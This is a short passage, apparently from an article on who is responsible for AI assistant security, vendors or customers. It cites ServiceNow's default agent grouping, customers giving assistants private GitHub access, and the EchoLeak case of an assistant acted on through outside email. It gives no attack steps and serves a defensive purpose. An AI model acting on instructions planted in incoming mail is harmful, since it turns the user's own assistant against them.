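Vendors should be responsible for default settings, because many customers never change them. By that rule, ServiceNow is responsible for grouping agents into teams automatically, while a customer who gives an assistant the key to private GitHub repositories is responsible for that access.

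A customer can't do its part if the vendor leaves out the feature, as apparently happened with EchoLeak. A company considering an assistant could therefore ask the vendor to demonstrate each item in the middle column before connecting the assistant to outside mail. If the vendor can't show which email led to a given action, the company should assume it won't be able to find out after an attack either.
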